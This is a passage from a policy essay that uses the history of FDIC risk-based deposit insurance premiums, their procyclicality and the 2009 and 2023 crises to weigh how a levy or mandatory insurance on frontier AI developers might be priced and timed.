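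This is the most direct evidence available that risk-based premiums work, but the rate schedules give a reason for caution, because the two funds' incentives differed mainly for seriously weak institutions. A well-capitalized bank with a CAMELS rating of 3, or an adequately capitalized bank rated 1 or 2, could save 3 basis points by reaching the best cell, whether it belonged to the bank fund or the thrift fund. At the end of 1995, about three quarters of the bank-fund members outside the best cell were in one of those two positions. A well-capitalized bank rated 4 or 5 could save 17 basis points in the bank fund but only 6 in the thrift fund.

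The lower level of premiums could instead explain some of the improvement. Bank-fund members earned more because they paid less in premiums. Retained profits add to a bank's capital, and earnings are one component of its CAMELS rating, so a bank that did nothing to reduce its risk could still have moved to a better class. Shoukry's comparison adjusts for each institution's capital and rating at the start of the quarter, but not for profits earned during it.

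Another result in the study may matter more for AI. Among institutions that all paid 23 basis points, Shoukry found no evidence that riskier ones earned more on average. Those with more capital tended to earn slightly more, perhaps partly because profitable banks accumulate capital. If ordinary banks gain almost nothing from extra risk, a small surcharge is enough to make it unattractive. But an AI developer might gain billions of dollars by releasing a powerful model before its rivals, and the surcharge would have to outweigh that gain.

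### Premiums, capital rules and supervision

Shoukry warns that it would be hard to isolate the effect of risk-based premiums by studying whether banks became safer after the premiums began in 1993, because the 1991 act also required regulators to restrict banks as their capital fell. Both rules used the same capital thresholds, so a bank that stayed above a threshold kept its premium low and also avoided restrictions.

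On a rough estimate, premiums were probably the weaker of the two incentives. An adequately capitalized bank with $1 billion of assets might have needed another $10 million of capital to count as well capitalized. If capital cost 5 percentage points a year more than deposits, raising it would have added $500,000 a year to the bank's costs. Its premium would have fallen by 3 basis points, or at most $300,000 a year. A bank that raised the capital anyway probably did so because of its regulators, its reputation or its chance of surviving a recession.

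The comparison between the two insurance funds avoids this problem, because members of both funds faced the same capital thresholds.

However, supervision did not make pricing unnecessary. Hovakimian and Kane (1996), in *Risk-Shifting by Federally Insured Commercial Banks*, found that regulators failed to stop large US banks from shifting risk to the FDIC between 1985 and 1994. The FDIC charged risk-based premiums in only the last two of those years, and within a narrow range of rates, so the finding is mostly evidence that supervisors did not control risk well while premiums were flat.

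Comparisons between countries also support risk-based premiums. Shoukry cites research by Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002) and by Hovakimian, Kane and Laeven (2003), which found less moral hazard where deposit insurers charged according to risk. But a country that can run such a system probably also has better bank examiners and more reliable accounts, either of which would reduce risk anyway. At the end of 2018, fewer than half of the members of the International Association of Deposit Insurers used any form of risk-based pricing.

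India may soon provide a better test. Shoukry suggests studying a country that already has deposit insurance and switches from a flat premium to a risk-based one. CenFA reports that India's deposit insurer made this switch on April 1, 2026. India's central bank announced the change in October 2025, so a study would have to allow for banks that began adjusting before it took effect.

### How banks responded in 2011

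In April 2011, the FDIC switched from charging banks on their domestic deposits to charging them on roughly all their liabilities. This removed a reason for banks to prefer other kinds of funding to domestic deposits. *The 2011 FDIC assessment on banks' managed liabilities* (Kreicher, McCauley and McGuire, 2013) gives the example of a large bank that paid 10 basis points on deposits and nothing on money it borrowed in financial markets before the change, and would pay 8 basis points on both after it.

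Banks responded quickly. Deposits rose from 66.7% of US-chartered banks' assets in September 2010 to 73.6% in mid-2012, a faster increase than any in the previous 30 years. The five largest banks, which had relied most on non-deposit funding, raised their ratio by almost 20 percentage points.

Some of this would have happened anyway. The Federal Reserve was buying about $600 billion of government bonds, which tends to create bank deposits, and Congress had temporarily given unlimited insurance to deposits that paid no interest. Kreicher and colleagues therefore compared US-chartered banks with foreign banks' US branches, most of which had no FDIC insurance and so owed no premiums.

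When the Federal Reserve bought bonds, it paid with reserves, which are deposits that banks hold at the central bank. After the FDIC changed the base for its premiums, US-chartered banks owed premiums on any money they borrowed to hold reserves, but most branches of foreign banks did not. The foreign banks' branches took about two thirds of the new reserves, although they had about $1.5 trillion of assets, compared with more than $10 trillion at US-chartered banks. In an earlier round of bond buying, before the change, they had taken between a quarter and a third.

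The pattern also appeared among foreign-owned institutions. From late 2010 to the end of 2011, reserves as a share of assets rose by less than 1 percentage point at those with FDIC insurance and by almost 6 points at those without it. Kreicher and colleagues found a similar difference between insured and uninsured offices of the same foreign bank, so differences in banks' health are unlikely to explain the pattern.

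This is strong evidence that a difference of a few basis points can change how banks fund themselves, which is easy for them to adjust. It is much weaker evidence that it changes how much risk they take, since a bank can replace market borrowing with deposits without changing its loans. The change in funding may still have helped the FDIC. *Should Bank Liability Structure Influence Deposit Insurance Pricing?* (Shibut 2002) had found that for most of the industry, the FDIC's exposure grew when banks moved away from domestic deposits. But deposits are not always stable, as the run on SVB showed, since the bank relied heavily on them.

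Kreicher and colleagues describe the effect on global financial stability as "at best ambiguous." US banks relied less on funding that can disappear in a crisis, but foreign banks gained market share and continued to use it. An AI levy that covered only American developers could similarly shift business to foreign ones, whose safety practices the American regulator could not inspect.

The banks also appear to have passed most of the new charge on to their lenders, since short-term interest rates fell by 5 to 10 basis points. Thrifts could not do this in 1995 because they were competing for depositors with banks that paid almost nothing for insurance. They kept offering similar interest rates, and their profits fell. If every AI developer owed the same levy, they could all raise their prices to cover it. A developer that owed more than its rivals would find it harder to pass on the difference,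 so the difference would be more likely to reduce its profits.

### Paying for one action

The discount that the FDIC proposed in June 2026 would instead reward large banks for preparing to be sold if they fail, whatever their chance of failing. Seay (2026) quotes the FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, as saying that when SVB failed, it could not quickly fill an online data room with accurate information. This made it harder for potential buyers to examine the bank. Hill argued that such delays lead to lower bids and greater losses for the insurance fund.

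Half of the discount, or 0.5 basis points, depends on the 48-hour data test, and Sullivan & Cromwell note that a bank that supplied only part of the information would get none of that half. The FDIC would repeat the test every three years and give at least four weeks' notice. The other half is for giving the FDIC access to the bank's data. A bank could start receiving it soon after signing up, though the FDIC expects to need four years to work through all participants. A bank that signed up but did not provide access would have to repay the money.

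The full discount is worth $10 million a year to a bank with an assessment base of $100 billion. The FDIC can award it without predicting whether the bank will fail, and the bank knows exactly what it has to do to earn it.

The size of the discount is harder to justify. If that bank has a 0.2% chance of failing each year, its preparations would need to save the fund $5 billion in a failure to be worth $10 million a year, which is conceivable for a bank of that size. If the chance is 0.02%, they would need to save $50 billion, which is not conceivable. Better preparation is worth more at a risky bank, but the FDIC would give safe and risky banks the same discount. It would also stop requiring the largest banks to demonstrate such abilities as part of their planning for failure. The discount would partly replace that rule, so a bank could refuse to demonstrate them if it did not think $10 million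 was worth the trouble.

A regulator could offer AI developers similar discounts. A developer might pay less if it showed, in an unannounced drill, that it could shut down every running copy of a model within an hour. Inspectors could check this without deciding whether the developer was riskier than its rivals. They would still need good reason to think that a fast shutdown made a catastrophe less likely. Developers might also neglect precautions that earned no discount.

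### Five developers and $1 billion

Suppose five developers of equal size pay an AI levy that raises $1 billion a year. Their risks are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 20 on an invented scale. The table compares three ways of charging them, with amounts in millions of dollars a year.

| Developer | Relative risk | Proportional rates | Compressed rates | Four safest pay nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 29 | 165 | 0 |
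| B | 2 | 57 | 187 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 114 | 209 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 229 | 216 | 0 |
| E | 20 | 571 | 223 | 571 |

Under proportional rates, each unit of risk costs $1 billion divided by 35, or about $28.6 million, and E pays about $543 million more than A. The compressed rates are proportional to 23, 26, 29, 30 and 31, which all appeared in the FDIC's 1993 schedule. They also raise $1 billion, but E pays only about $58 million more than A. In the last column, the regulator exempts everyone except E, much as the FDIC exempted most banks starting in 1996, and the levy raises only $571 million.

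Suppose D could halve its risk, from 8 to 4, by spending $80 million a year on security. If the rates stayed the same, D would save $114 million a year in charges under the proportional schedule, so it would buy the extra security. Under the compressed schedule it would save only $7 million, so it would not. It would not buy the security under the last schedule either, because its charge would stay the same, even though that schedule has the widest gap between the highest and lowest charges.

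Requiring the levy to raise $1 billion every time would weaken the incentive. If E cut its risk from 20 to 10 and each unit still cost $28.6 million, E would save $286 million. But if the regulator kept the total at $1 billion, the cost per unit would rise to $40 million. E would then save only $171 million, and each of its rivals would pay 40% more because E had become safer. A regulator that wants to reduce risk should set a fixed price per unit of risk and let revenue fall.

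These savings would cover a security program or outside tests, but they are small compared with what developers spend on their largest decisions. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) puts Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026 at up to $205 billion. At that rate, Alphabet would spend more in an average day than the $543 million gap between E and A.

Delaying a model can cost more than securing it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Suppose such a delay pushes back the model's release by six weeks and costs only the extra profit the model would have earned in that time. If the model would add $4.7 billion a year to profits, the delay would cost about $543 million, as much as E would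 save in a year by becoming as safe as A.

One delay is unlikely to make the riskiest developer the safest. If it cut E's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18, E would save $57 million a year under proportional rates. The first year's saving would cover the cost of the delay only if the new model would add less than about $500 million a year to profits. Investors who value Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion presumably hope its new models will add much more. The saving would continue for as long as the risk stayed lower, but a developer that delayed every model would bear the cost each time.

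Anthropic chose to delay without any levy, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Developers sometimes give up money for safety, out of concern for the public or for their own reputations. A levy is meant for cases where those motives are too weak.

### The race between developers

Racing between developers strengthens the case that no likely levy would be large enough to change what they do. Suppose each of two developers would gain $10 billion by releasing a model early, whatever the other did, because it would take that much business from its rival. If both release early, the gains cancel out and the public is left with two hastily tested models. The developers would be no worse off if both waited, but one that waited alone would lose $10 billion of business to its rival. A $543 million surcharge for releasing early would not change either developer's decision, because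 each would still gain almost $9.5 billion by doing so.

A surcharge of $11 billion would persuade both developers to wait. Neither would then have to pay it or lose business to the other, but the surcharge would have to be as large as the prize each was racing for. It would work only if every serious competitor faced the same charge, because a rival outside the regulator's reach could still release early and take the $10 billion.

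So the incentive to race would outweigh a levy of $1 billion a year, but not necessarily a levy based on expected harm. In the earlier example, a hypothetical developer faced a corrective charge of $18 billion a year and could save $9 billion of it by halving its risk. A charge that large could be comparable to the gain from an early release. But it is doubtful whether any government would impose it, given how cautiously the FDIC treated even small differences between banks.

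Prices could also affect a company through its board and investors. A director who learns that the company pays 20 times as much as a rival of the same size has a reason to ask why. If investors value a company at 20 times its annual profit, an extra charge of $543 million a year would cut its value by about $11 billion. This would be less than 1% of Anthropic's value, but executives who own shares would notice it. An extra charge of $58 million a year would cut the company's value by only about $1.2 billion.

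Investors seem to pay attention to such charges. Shoukry cites a 1998 study by Cornett, Mehran and Tehranian of how bank shares reacted to news about risk-based premiums before the premiums took effect. Healthy banks gained from news that made the new system more likely, and risky banks lost. Investors cannot easily react to an individual bank's classification, however, because it is confidential. If an AI regulator published its rates, investors would put more pressure on developers, but developers would also have more reason to contest the rates.

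### Conditions as well as prices

An insurer can charge a risky customer more, but it can also inspect the customer, require particular precautions, leave the customer to bear part of any loss, or refuse coverage. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Trout asks when these methods prevent more harm than insurance causes by encouraging carelessness.

Whether a price difference changes what companies do depends partly on what makes them careless. Trout finds several problems in AI that an insurer might correct, besides developers' inability to pay for a catastrophe. The race for customers distorts how developers divide their research budgets, and each one bears the full cost of safety research that also benefits its rivals. An accident as notorious as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would damage every developer's reputation, but no single developer has enough reason to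 protect the whole industry from it. Founders may also be too optimistic about their own products, and an insurer that stands to lose money could give them a more sober estimate of the risk.

These problems give insurers an opportunity, but they may not take it. Trout notes that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business. For AI, Trout recommends that the government require the few major developers to insure against catastrophes, in a way that leads to a single specialized insurer, preferably a mutual. With only one insurer, a developer could not avoid strict conditions by switching to a more lenient competitor. Trout would also bar developers from meeting the requirement with pure captives, which are insurers owned by the firm they insure. A developer insured this way would have no outsider pressing it to be careful.

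Such an insurer could influence developers much more than its prices alone would. Under the proportional schedule, E could pay $543 million more than A and carry on as before. If the law required insurance and the insurer refused to cover E until it improved its security, E would have to comply or stop operating. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars would then delay a release even if the delay cost far more than any surcharge. But the insurer's power would then come mainly from the government's requirement, and the insurer would be acting much like a licensing agency.

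The insurer would also need enough of its own money at stake to make inspections worthwhile. Suppose better security would cut a developer's yearly chance of catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. If the insurer's liability were capped at $500 million, its expected loss would fall by $500,000 a year, which would not pay for many inspectors. With a $20 billion cap, it would fall by $20 million a year, enough to pay for a serious inspection team. The small specialist policies now on sale give insurers little reason to examine catastrophic risks closely.

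An insurer with only five customers might also find it hard to refuse to cover one. It could lose a fifth of its premiums, and the government might object to the closure of a leading AI company.

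## Charges that rise after losses

Zions Bancorporation, a regional banking company in Utah, earned $502 million in 2007 and paid $6.5 million for deposit insurance. In 2009 it lost $1.2 billion and paid $100.5 million. *The Procyclicality of FDIC Deposit Insurance Premiums* (Hess and Rhee 2022) uses Zions as an example of procyclical premiums, which are low in good times and rise in bad ones. An AI levy with this pattern would cost developers little while they were taking the risk and a lot after the harm was done.

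A bank's premium can rise in a slump because its own condition worsens, or because other banks fail and drain the insurance fund, and the FDIC raises everyone's rates. Suppose a bank with $1 billion of deposits paid the lowest rate in 2008, 5 basis points, and fell into Risk Category III that winter. The downgrade would have raised its annual bill from $500,000 to $2.8 million. In January 2009 the FDIC added 7 basis points to every rate, which would have raised the bill to $3.5 million. The first increase, $2.3 million, reflects the bank's own risk, though it comes late if the bank made its bad loans years earlier. The other $700,000 is unrelated to the bank's own risk, since a bank of the same size with no bad loans would have paid it too.

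### How a fixed target moves the rate

The FDIC's rates depended heavily on the fund's balance because the law set a target for it. Konstas, in *A Moving-Average Formula for Calculating Deposit Insurance Assessments*, gives the amount that banks must pay each year to keep the fund at exactly 1.25% of insured deposits:

premiums = costs + 1.25% × growth in insured deposits − interest earned on the fund

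Suppose banks hold $1 trillion of insured deposits and the insurance fund has its full $12.5 billion, which earns 6%, or $750 million a year. In a quiet year, failures and running costs take $200 million, and deposits grow by $40 billion, which requires another $500 million in reserves. Interest covers both, so banks pay nothing. In a bad year, failures cost $6 billion and deposits don't grow. After interest, banks owe $5.25 billion, or 52.5 basis points of insured deposits, regardless of how carefully each bank has lent.

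Konstas applied the rule to the years from 1940 to 1995. The required rate would have been manageable until the late 1980s, then would have reached 49 basis points in 1990 and 62.8 in 1991 before dropping to zero in 1992. The charges would have taken about 75% of banks' profits in 1990 and 85% in 1991. This was the strictest version of the rule, since the law also let the FDIC charge at least 23 basis points and take up to 15 years to refill the fund.

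Konstas would smooth the rate by basing it on average costs over the previous four or six years. Either version would have cut the 1991 rate to about 30 basis points. Shaffer (1997), in *Deposit Insurance Pricing*, would go further and hold the industry's average rate constant, somewhere between 9 and 15 basis points of deposits. The fund would grow in good years and shrink in bad ones, and the government would lend it money if it ran out. Shaffer roughly estimated that volatile rates cost $1.2 billion a year or more, mainly because investors want a higher return from banks with volatile profits. The argument for a constant rate is sound as long as later premiums can repay the loan.

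### How the fund ran out in 2009

When the FDIC began charging every bank again in 2007, older banks' credits for past payments offset much of the new revenue. According to *Crisis and Response*, the FDIC's history of the period, the reserve ratio rose only from 1.21% to 1.22% that year.

Twenty-five banks failed in 2008 and 140 in 2009. The fund fell from $52.8 billion to $45.2 billion in the second quarter of 2008, mostly because the FDIC set aside money for failures it expected. The reserve ratio dropped below 1.15%, so the law required the FDIC to adopt a plan to restore it. The increase of 7 basis points was part of that plan.

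In mid-2009 the FDIC imposed a special assessment, a one-time charge on top of regular premiums, which raised $5.5 billion. That was more than the $3.7 billion that banks as a whole lost in the quarter when they incurred it. The fund's balance still went below zero in the next quarter and ended the year at minus $20.9 billion.

The FDIC still had cash when the fund's balance was negative, because it had deducted $44 billion from the balance to cover expected failures. But its cash and Treasury securities had fallen from over $53 billion to under $30 billion in the year to June 2009, and the FDIC forecast that they would run short early in 2010.

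The FDIC made banks pay more than three years of regular premiums in advance instead of charging another special assessment, and collected $45.7 billion on December 30, 2009. Each bank recorded the payment as an asset and counted it as an expense only as each quarter's premium came due, so the payment did not immediately reduce its profits or capital. Banks could spare the money because their cash still averaged 8% of assets after the payment, compared with 5% before the crisis. The FDIC would have had to pay interest if it had borrowed from the Treasury, whereas the prepayment was in effect an interest-free loan from the banks.

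Prepayment solved the fund's shortage of cash but did not lower the increased rates, which stayed in force until mid-2011. The fund's balance was positive again by then.

### Did the higher rates reduce lending?

In 2001 the FDIC warned that steep premiums in a recession could reduce lending "at precisely the wrong time in the business cycle." This effect is hard to test because troubled banks usually pay higher premiums and would lend less even without them. Hess and Rhee therefore studied changes to the whole premium schedule and excluded banks that changed risk category at the time.

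Hess and Rhee also had to allow for the recession, so they compared 8,151 banks with 5,534 credit unions. Credit unions are nonprofit lenders that compete with banks for some of the same customers, but a separate federal agency insures their deposits and sets its own charges. For each change in rates, they compared loan growth in the quarter before with the quarter after.

After the FDIC raised rates by 7 basis points in early 2009, banks' quarterly loan growth fell by 1.6 percentage points relative to credit unions'. A bank whose loans would have grown by 1% would have seen them shrink by 0.6%. After the FDIC cut rates in April 2011, growth rose by 0.3 points. Among banks with less than $100 million in assets, loan growth fell by 2 points after the increase and rose by 1.4 after the cut. The effects on banks with more than $10 billion were not statistically significant. Hess and Rhee think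 small banks reacted more because they rely more on deposits. They found no clear sign that banks passed the cost on by paying depositors less.

The credit unions' insurer raised its charges in late 2009 and late 2010, while banks' rates stayed the same. Credit unions' loan growth then fell by 1.4 and 0.5 points relative to banks'. This supports the study's conclusion, since the group whose charges rose was the one whose loan growth fell relative to the other's. But the results would look similar if bank lending had collapsed early in 2009 and then gradually recovered relative to credit unions'. Testing quarters in which neither group's charges changed would help to distinguish these explanations, but for the crisis years Hess and Rhee report only the four quarters with changes.

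Banks and credit unions also make different kinds of loans. Real estate made up 72% of the average bank's loans and 38% of the average credit union's. Credit unions made few business loans, a type of lending that fell sharply at banks in early 2009. To account for these differences, Hess and Rhee compared only small institutions and weighted them so that the two groups had the same average size and mix of loans. Lending at banks still fell by about 2 points after the increase, but one of the other three results disappeared.

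The size of the effect is harder to believe than its direction. A typical bank with $1 billion of loans had about $1.3 billion of deposits, so the increase cost it roughly $900,000 a year. If it kept capital equal to 10% of its assets, losing that much capital would force it to cut lending by $9 million, but the study implies a cut of $16 million in a single quarter. Some banks may have stopped making loans that were barely profitable, but part of the decline probably had other causes.

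A check using the 1995 gap between the rates charged by the banks' and thrifts' funds raises the same doubt. Hess and Rhee estimate that when bank-fund members' rates fell by 19 basis points, their quarterly loan growth rose by 24 percentage points relative to thrift-fund members'. A saving that small could hardly have caused so large an increase. When thrift-fund members got their own cut in 1997, their lending did not clearly respond. Hess and Rhee suggest that these members had expected the cut and adjusted beforehand.

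The 2011 cut was also unusual because the FDIC applied the lower rates to a broader base to raise the same total. Small banks' share of all assessments fell from about 30% to 20%, so they paid less, while large banks together paid more. That fits the finding that only small banks lent more. For large banks in 2009, the best estimate is a decline of about 1.2 points, with a margin of error from a 4-point decline to a 2-point rise. There are too few large banks to conclude that the increase had no effect on them.

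### Paying more instead of shrinking

Rising premiums may still do less damage in a recession than the main alternative, which is to require a bank to hold more capital as its risk grows. *Risk-Based Capital Standards, Deposit Insurance, and Procyclicality* (Pennacchi, 2004) compares the two.

The bank in the earlier example of Merton's formula owes depositors $1 billion. If its assets fall from $1.08 billion to $1.04 billion, it has $40 million of capital left. If regulators require capital equal to 8% of deposits and the bank cannot raise any from shareholders, it has to sell $500 million of assets and repay half its deposits. If regulators instead let it operate with less capital and charged a fair premium, the premium would rise from about $1.4 million to $6.3 million a year. The bank would then have about $5 million less to lend, instead of $500 million less.

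Real regulators usually give banks time to rebuild their capital, so the contrast is more extreme than in practice, but Pennacchi proves that its direction holds under most models of what a guarantee is worth. He recommends letting capital fall somewhat in a recession while premiums rise. Lenders treat companies without a guarantee similarly, accepting less capital in a recession but charging more for it. The drawback is that a bank with less capital is more likely to fail, and the higher premium compensates the insurer for that risk without removing it.

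Pennacchi would also smooth the premiums by dividing each bank's insurance into overlapping long-term contracts. With five-year contracts, each would cover a fifth of the bank's deposits, and one would expire each year. The insurer would price its replacement based on the bank's current risk, and the other four would keep their old rates.

The table shows invented rates, in basis points, for a bank that gets into trouble in year 2 and recovers by year 4. The five-year rates move less than the one-year rates because a bank in trouble today may recover before the contract ends, and a healthy one may weaken.

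| Year | One-year rate | Rate on a new five-year contract | What the bank pays with five overlapping contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 90 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 50 | 30 | 23 |
| 4 | 10 | 15 | 23 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 23 |
| 6 | 10 | 15 | 23 |
| 7 | 10 | 15 | 18 |
| 8 | 10 | 15 | 15 |

In year 2 the bank renews one contract at 40 and keeps four at 15, so it pays an average of 20. It pays for its bad years, but over a long period.

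Pennacchi estimated fair premiums for 42 large banking companies from 1987 to 1996. For First Chicago NBD, a one-year contract would have cost 92 basis points in 1991, while five-year contracts would have cost 16 that year and less than 20 in every other year. Longer contracts smooth rates but cost more on average, because the insurer can't raise rates quickly when losses mount. In a long simulation, the average fair premium was 4.7 basis points with one-year contracts and 6.2 with five-year contracts.

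Moral hazard also gets worse. A bank that turns reckless pays the new price on only a fifth of its deposits in the first year, so Pennacchi warns that supervisors would have to watch it more closely. But the prices in his contracts depend only on the insurer's expected future losses on each bank, not on the fund's balance, so other banks' failures would not raise a careful bank's premium.

### Who paid for the rescue of 2023

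When the FDIC protected uninsured depositors at SVB and Signature, it used a legal exception for threats to the whole financial system. The law requires the FDIC to recover the cost of that exception through special assessments, so it had to charge for the loss afterward.

Under the FDIC's *Special Assessment Pursuant to Systemic Risk Determination* (2023), banks owed 3.36 basis points a quarter on their estimated uninsured deposits, to raise $16.3 billion over a planned eight quarters. A bank charged on $100 billion of these deposits would owe $33.6 million a quarter, or about $269 million in all. No bank with less than $5 billion in assets had to pay, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC issues final special assessment to recover Deposit Insurance Fund losses* (2023). Reorg reports that 114 banking organizations had to pay, and that those with more than $50 billion in assets bore nearly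 all of the cost.

The FDIC reasoned that the banks that had gained most from the rescue should pay for it. Uninsured deposits are a sensible measure of that gain, because banks with many of them had the most to lose if the runs spread. Spreading the bill over two years also made it easier to bear than the 2009 charge. But SVB and Signature, whose failures caused the loss, no longer existed to pay. The charge could have discouraged other banks from relying on uninsured deposits only if they had foreseen both the rescue and how the FDIC would divide its cost.

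Although the FDIC set the charge after the loss, it still had to revise its estimate of the loss. The estimated cost of protecting uninsured depositors rose to $19.2 billion by March 2024 and later fell. By late 2025, the FDIC was on course to collect $16.9 billion, more than it then expected to need, so it reduced the rate.

### A bigger fund and no automatic rebates

The FDIC's main remedy since 2010 has been to save more in good times. Its staff simulated the fund from 1950 to 2010 and found that moderate, steady rates would have kept it above zero through both banking crises, but only if the reserve ratio had exceeded 2% before each one. The FDIC therefore set a long-term goal of 2% for the ratio.

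Congress helped by removing the cap on the fund and ending compulsory dividends. The FDIC then suspended dividends indefinitely and planned small rate cuts instead. Under its schedule, the lowest initial rate for an established small bank would fall from 3 basis points to 2 when the fund's reserve ratio reached 2%, and to 1 when it reached 2.5%. Unlike after the 1996 law, safe banks would keep paying something even when the fund was very large. The scorecard for large banks used earlier warning signs and was meant to address the other source of procyclicality, a bank's own deterioration.

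These are good remedies, but they require patience. The FDIC proposed lower rates in June 2026, when the ratio was 1.43%. It cited the fund's financial health (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*). By the FDIC's own simulation, however, the fund is not yet healthy enough to get through a severe crisis with steady rates. Cutting premiums now makes it more likely that the FDIC will have to raise them during the next crisis.

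### How a levy might rise and fall for AI

An AI levy could be procyclical even if it didn't pay into a fund, because regulators would learn from events. Suppose a regulator wants to charge five identical developers for the risk of a $1 trillion disaster. It thinks there is a 10% chance that each developer's yearly risk is 1 in 100, and a 90% chance that it is 1 in 10,000. The fair charge is about $1.1 billion a year for each developer.

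If ten years pass without a disaster, the regulator should become slightly more confident that the risk is low, and the charge should fall to about $730 million. If a disaster then happens, the higher risk looks much more likely, and the charge should jump to about $8.7 billion. The four surviving developers would each owe 12 times as much as before, though none of them had changed anything.

This rise reflects real evidence of danger, unlike one caused by an empty fund, but the charge was too low beforehand. The example assumes that the risk stays constant, but during an investment boom developers would be training more capable models and hurrying to release them. Ten years without losses from weaker models are poor evidence about the next year with stronger ones. A regulator could guard against this by refusing to lower the rate just because there had been no losses, and by raising it as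 tests showed that models had dangerous abilities.

It could also charge a fixed price for each unit of computing power used in training. Developers would then pay most in a boom, when they train most. Shaffer suggested a similar surcharge on bank profits, which would rise in good years and shrink in bad ones. Computing power is a poor measure of how careful a developer is, but the charge would at least bring in money at the right time.

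Pennacchi's overlapping contracts would suit AI developers less well than banks, because a developer's models may change completely within five years. A better version would fix the rate for each model rather than each company. After a disaster, developers would keep paying the old rates on existing models and pay the higher rate only on new ones. This would protect their existing income while making them think harder about what to build next. If an existing model turned out to be dangerous, the regulator would have to restrict it directly.

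### Whether to charge survivors more

After a disaster, the surviving developers might lose customers and investors just as they needed money to check their own models. They might also have little spare cash. Anthropic, for example, has promised to spend far more on computing than it holds in cash. A company in that position could cut safety research first, because the research brings in no revenue.

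On the other hand, a charge that slows AI development after a disaster may benefit the public. Reduced bank lending makes a recession worse because sound businesses lose credit, but if developers train fewer models after a disaster, investigators have time to find out what went wrong before someone repeats it. Useful products would also arrive later, but that delay seems reasonable if the cause is still unknown.

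That argument supports charging developers more for the next model they train, but not billing them for the last disaster. A developer can avoid a charge on new training runs by waiting. It owes its share of another developer's damages whether it waits or not, so the bill gives it no reason to slow down unless it runs short of money. The bill can even make a developer less careful by reducing what it has to lose. A developer worth $400 billion that has to pay $150 billion toward a rival's damages has only $250 billion at stake in a disaster of its own.

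If one bank's failure raised everyone's premiums, banks might watch each other more closely. Shaffer noted this possible benefit of charging survivors for past losses, but doubted that it could work among more than 9,000 banks. Five developers could watch each other much more easily, and shared residual liability relies on their doing so. But they would have to believe, years in advance, that they would be billed for each other's losses.

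If a regulator raised the charge on new models, it could let developers pay part of it by funding safety work outside the company. For example, if the charge rose from $100 million to $500 million, the regulator might let a developer pay $200 million of it this way. An independent body would have to choose the projects, because companies would otherwise count research they had already planned.

### Charging at training, at release or after a loss

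A charge at training comes when it can most influence a developer's decisions, because the developer can still make the model smaller, wait, or not train it at all. It also covers dangers that arise before release, such as theft of the model or misbehavior inside the company. But nobody knows exactly what a model can do until the developer has trained it, so the regulator would have to guess.

By the time of release, the regulator would have test results and could charge more for a model that was good at hacking or biology. But a charge only at release would miss models that developers keep for their own use, and might encourage them to keep the most dangerous ones in-house. It would also come after the developer had spent most of the project's budget, when canceling would be painful.

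Charging at both points would avoid some of these problems. A developer might pay $100 million before training and then, depending on the tests, get $60 million back or owe another $200 million at release. It could then pay a yearly charge for as long as it kept the model in use. A developer that published the weights could never withdraw them, so it would have to pay for all the later risk at once.

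Charging developers after a loss does not require forecasting how likely the loss was, but a judgment-proof developer will ignore any part of the bill that it could not pay. If it also expects the government to waive some of the rest, it has even less reason to be careful.

### When one loss is larger than the fund

The FDIC's fund could run a $20.9 billion deficit in 2009 because thousands of surviving banks would keep paying premiums. They prepaid $45.7 billion to cover 13 quarters, or about $14 billion a year, so the deficit equaled roughly 18 months of premiums. The FDIC could also have borrowed from the Treasury, which had good reason to expect repayment.

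If an AI fund held $50 billion and collected $5 billion a year, a $1 trillion disaster would leave it $950 billion short, or 190 years of payments. Raising the levy tenfold would cut that to 19 years, but only if the developers survived the higher charge, and one of the five might already be bankrupt. Shaffer could argue that a government loan to the banks' fund was no subsidy, because later premiums would repay it. The AI developers could not realistically repay such a loan, so taxpayers or the victims would bear most of the cost.

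A law creating an AI fund would therefore have to decide in advance how to divide the money if it couldn't cover every claim. If the fund paid claims in the order they arrived, it might pay the first $50 billion in full and nothing on the rest. Dividing the money in proportion to losses would give every victim 5 cents on the dollar. It might make more sense to use the fund for emergency relief, which people need before any court can decide who was at fault. Fifty billion dollars could provide $10,000 each to five million people within weeks, while the government worked out how much of the remaining loss to cover.
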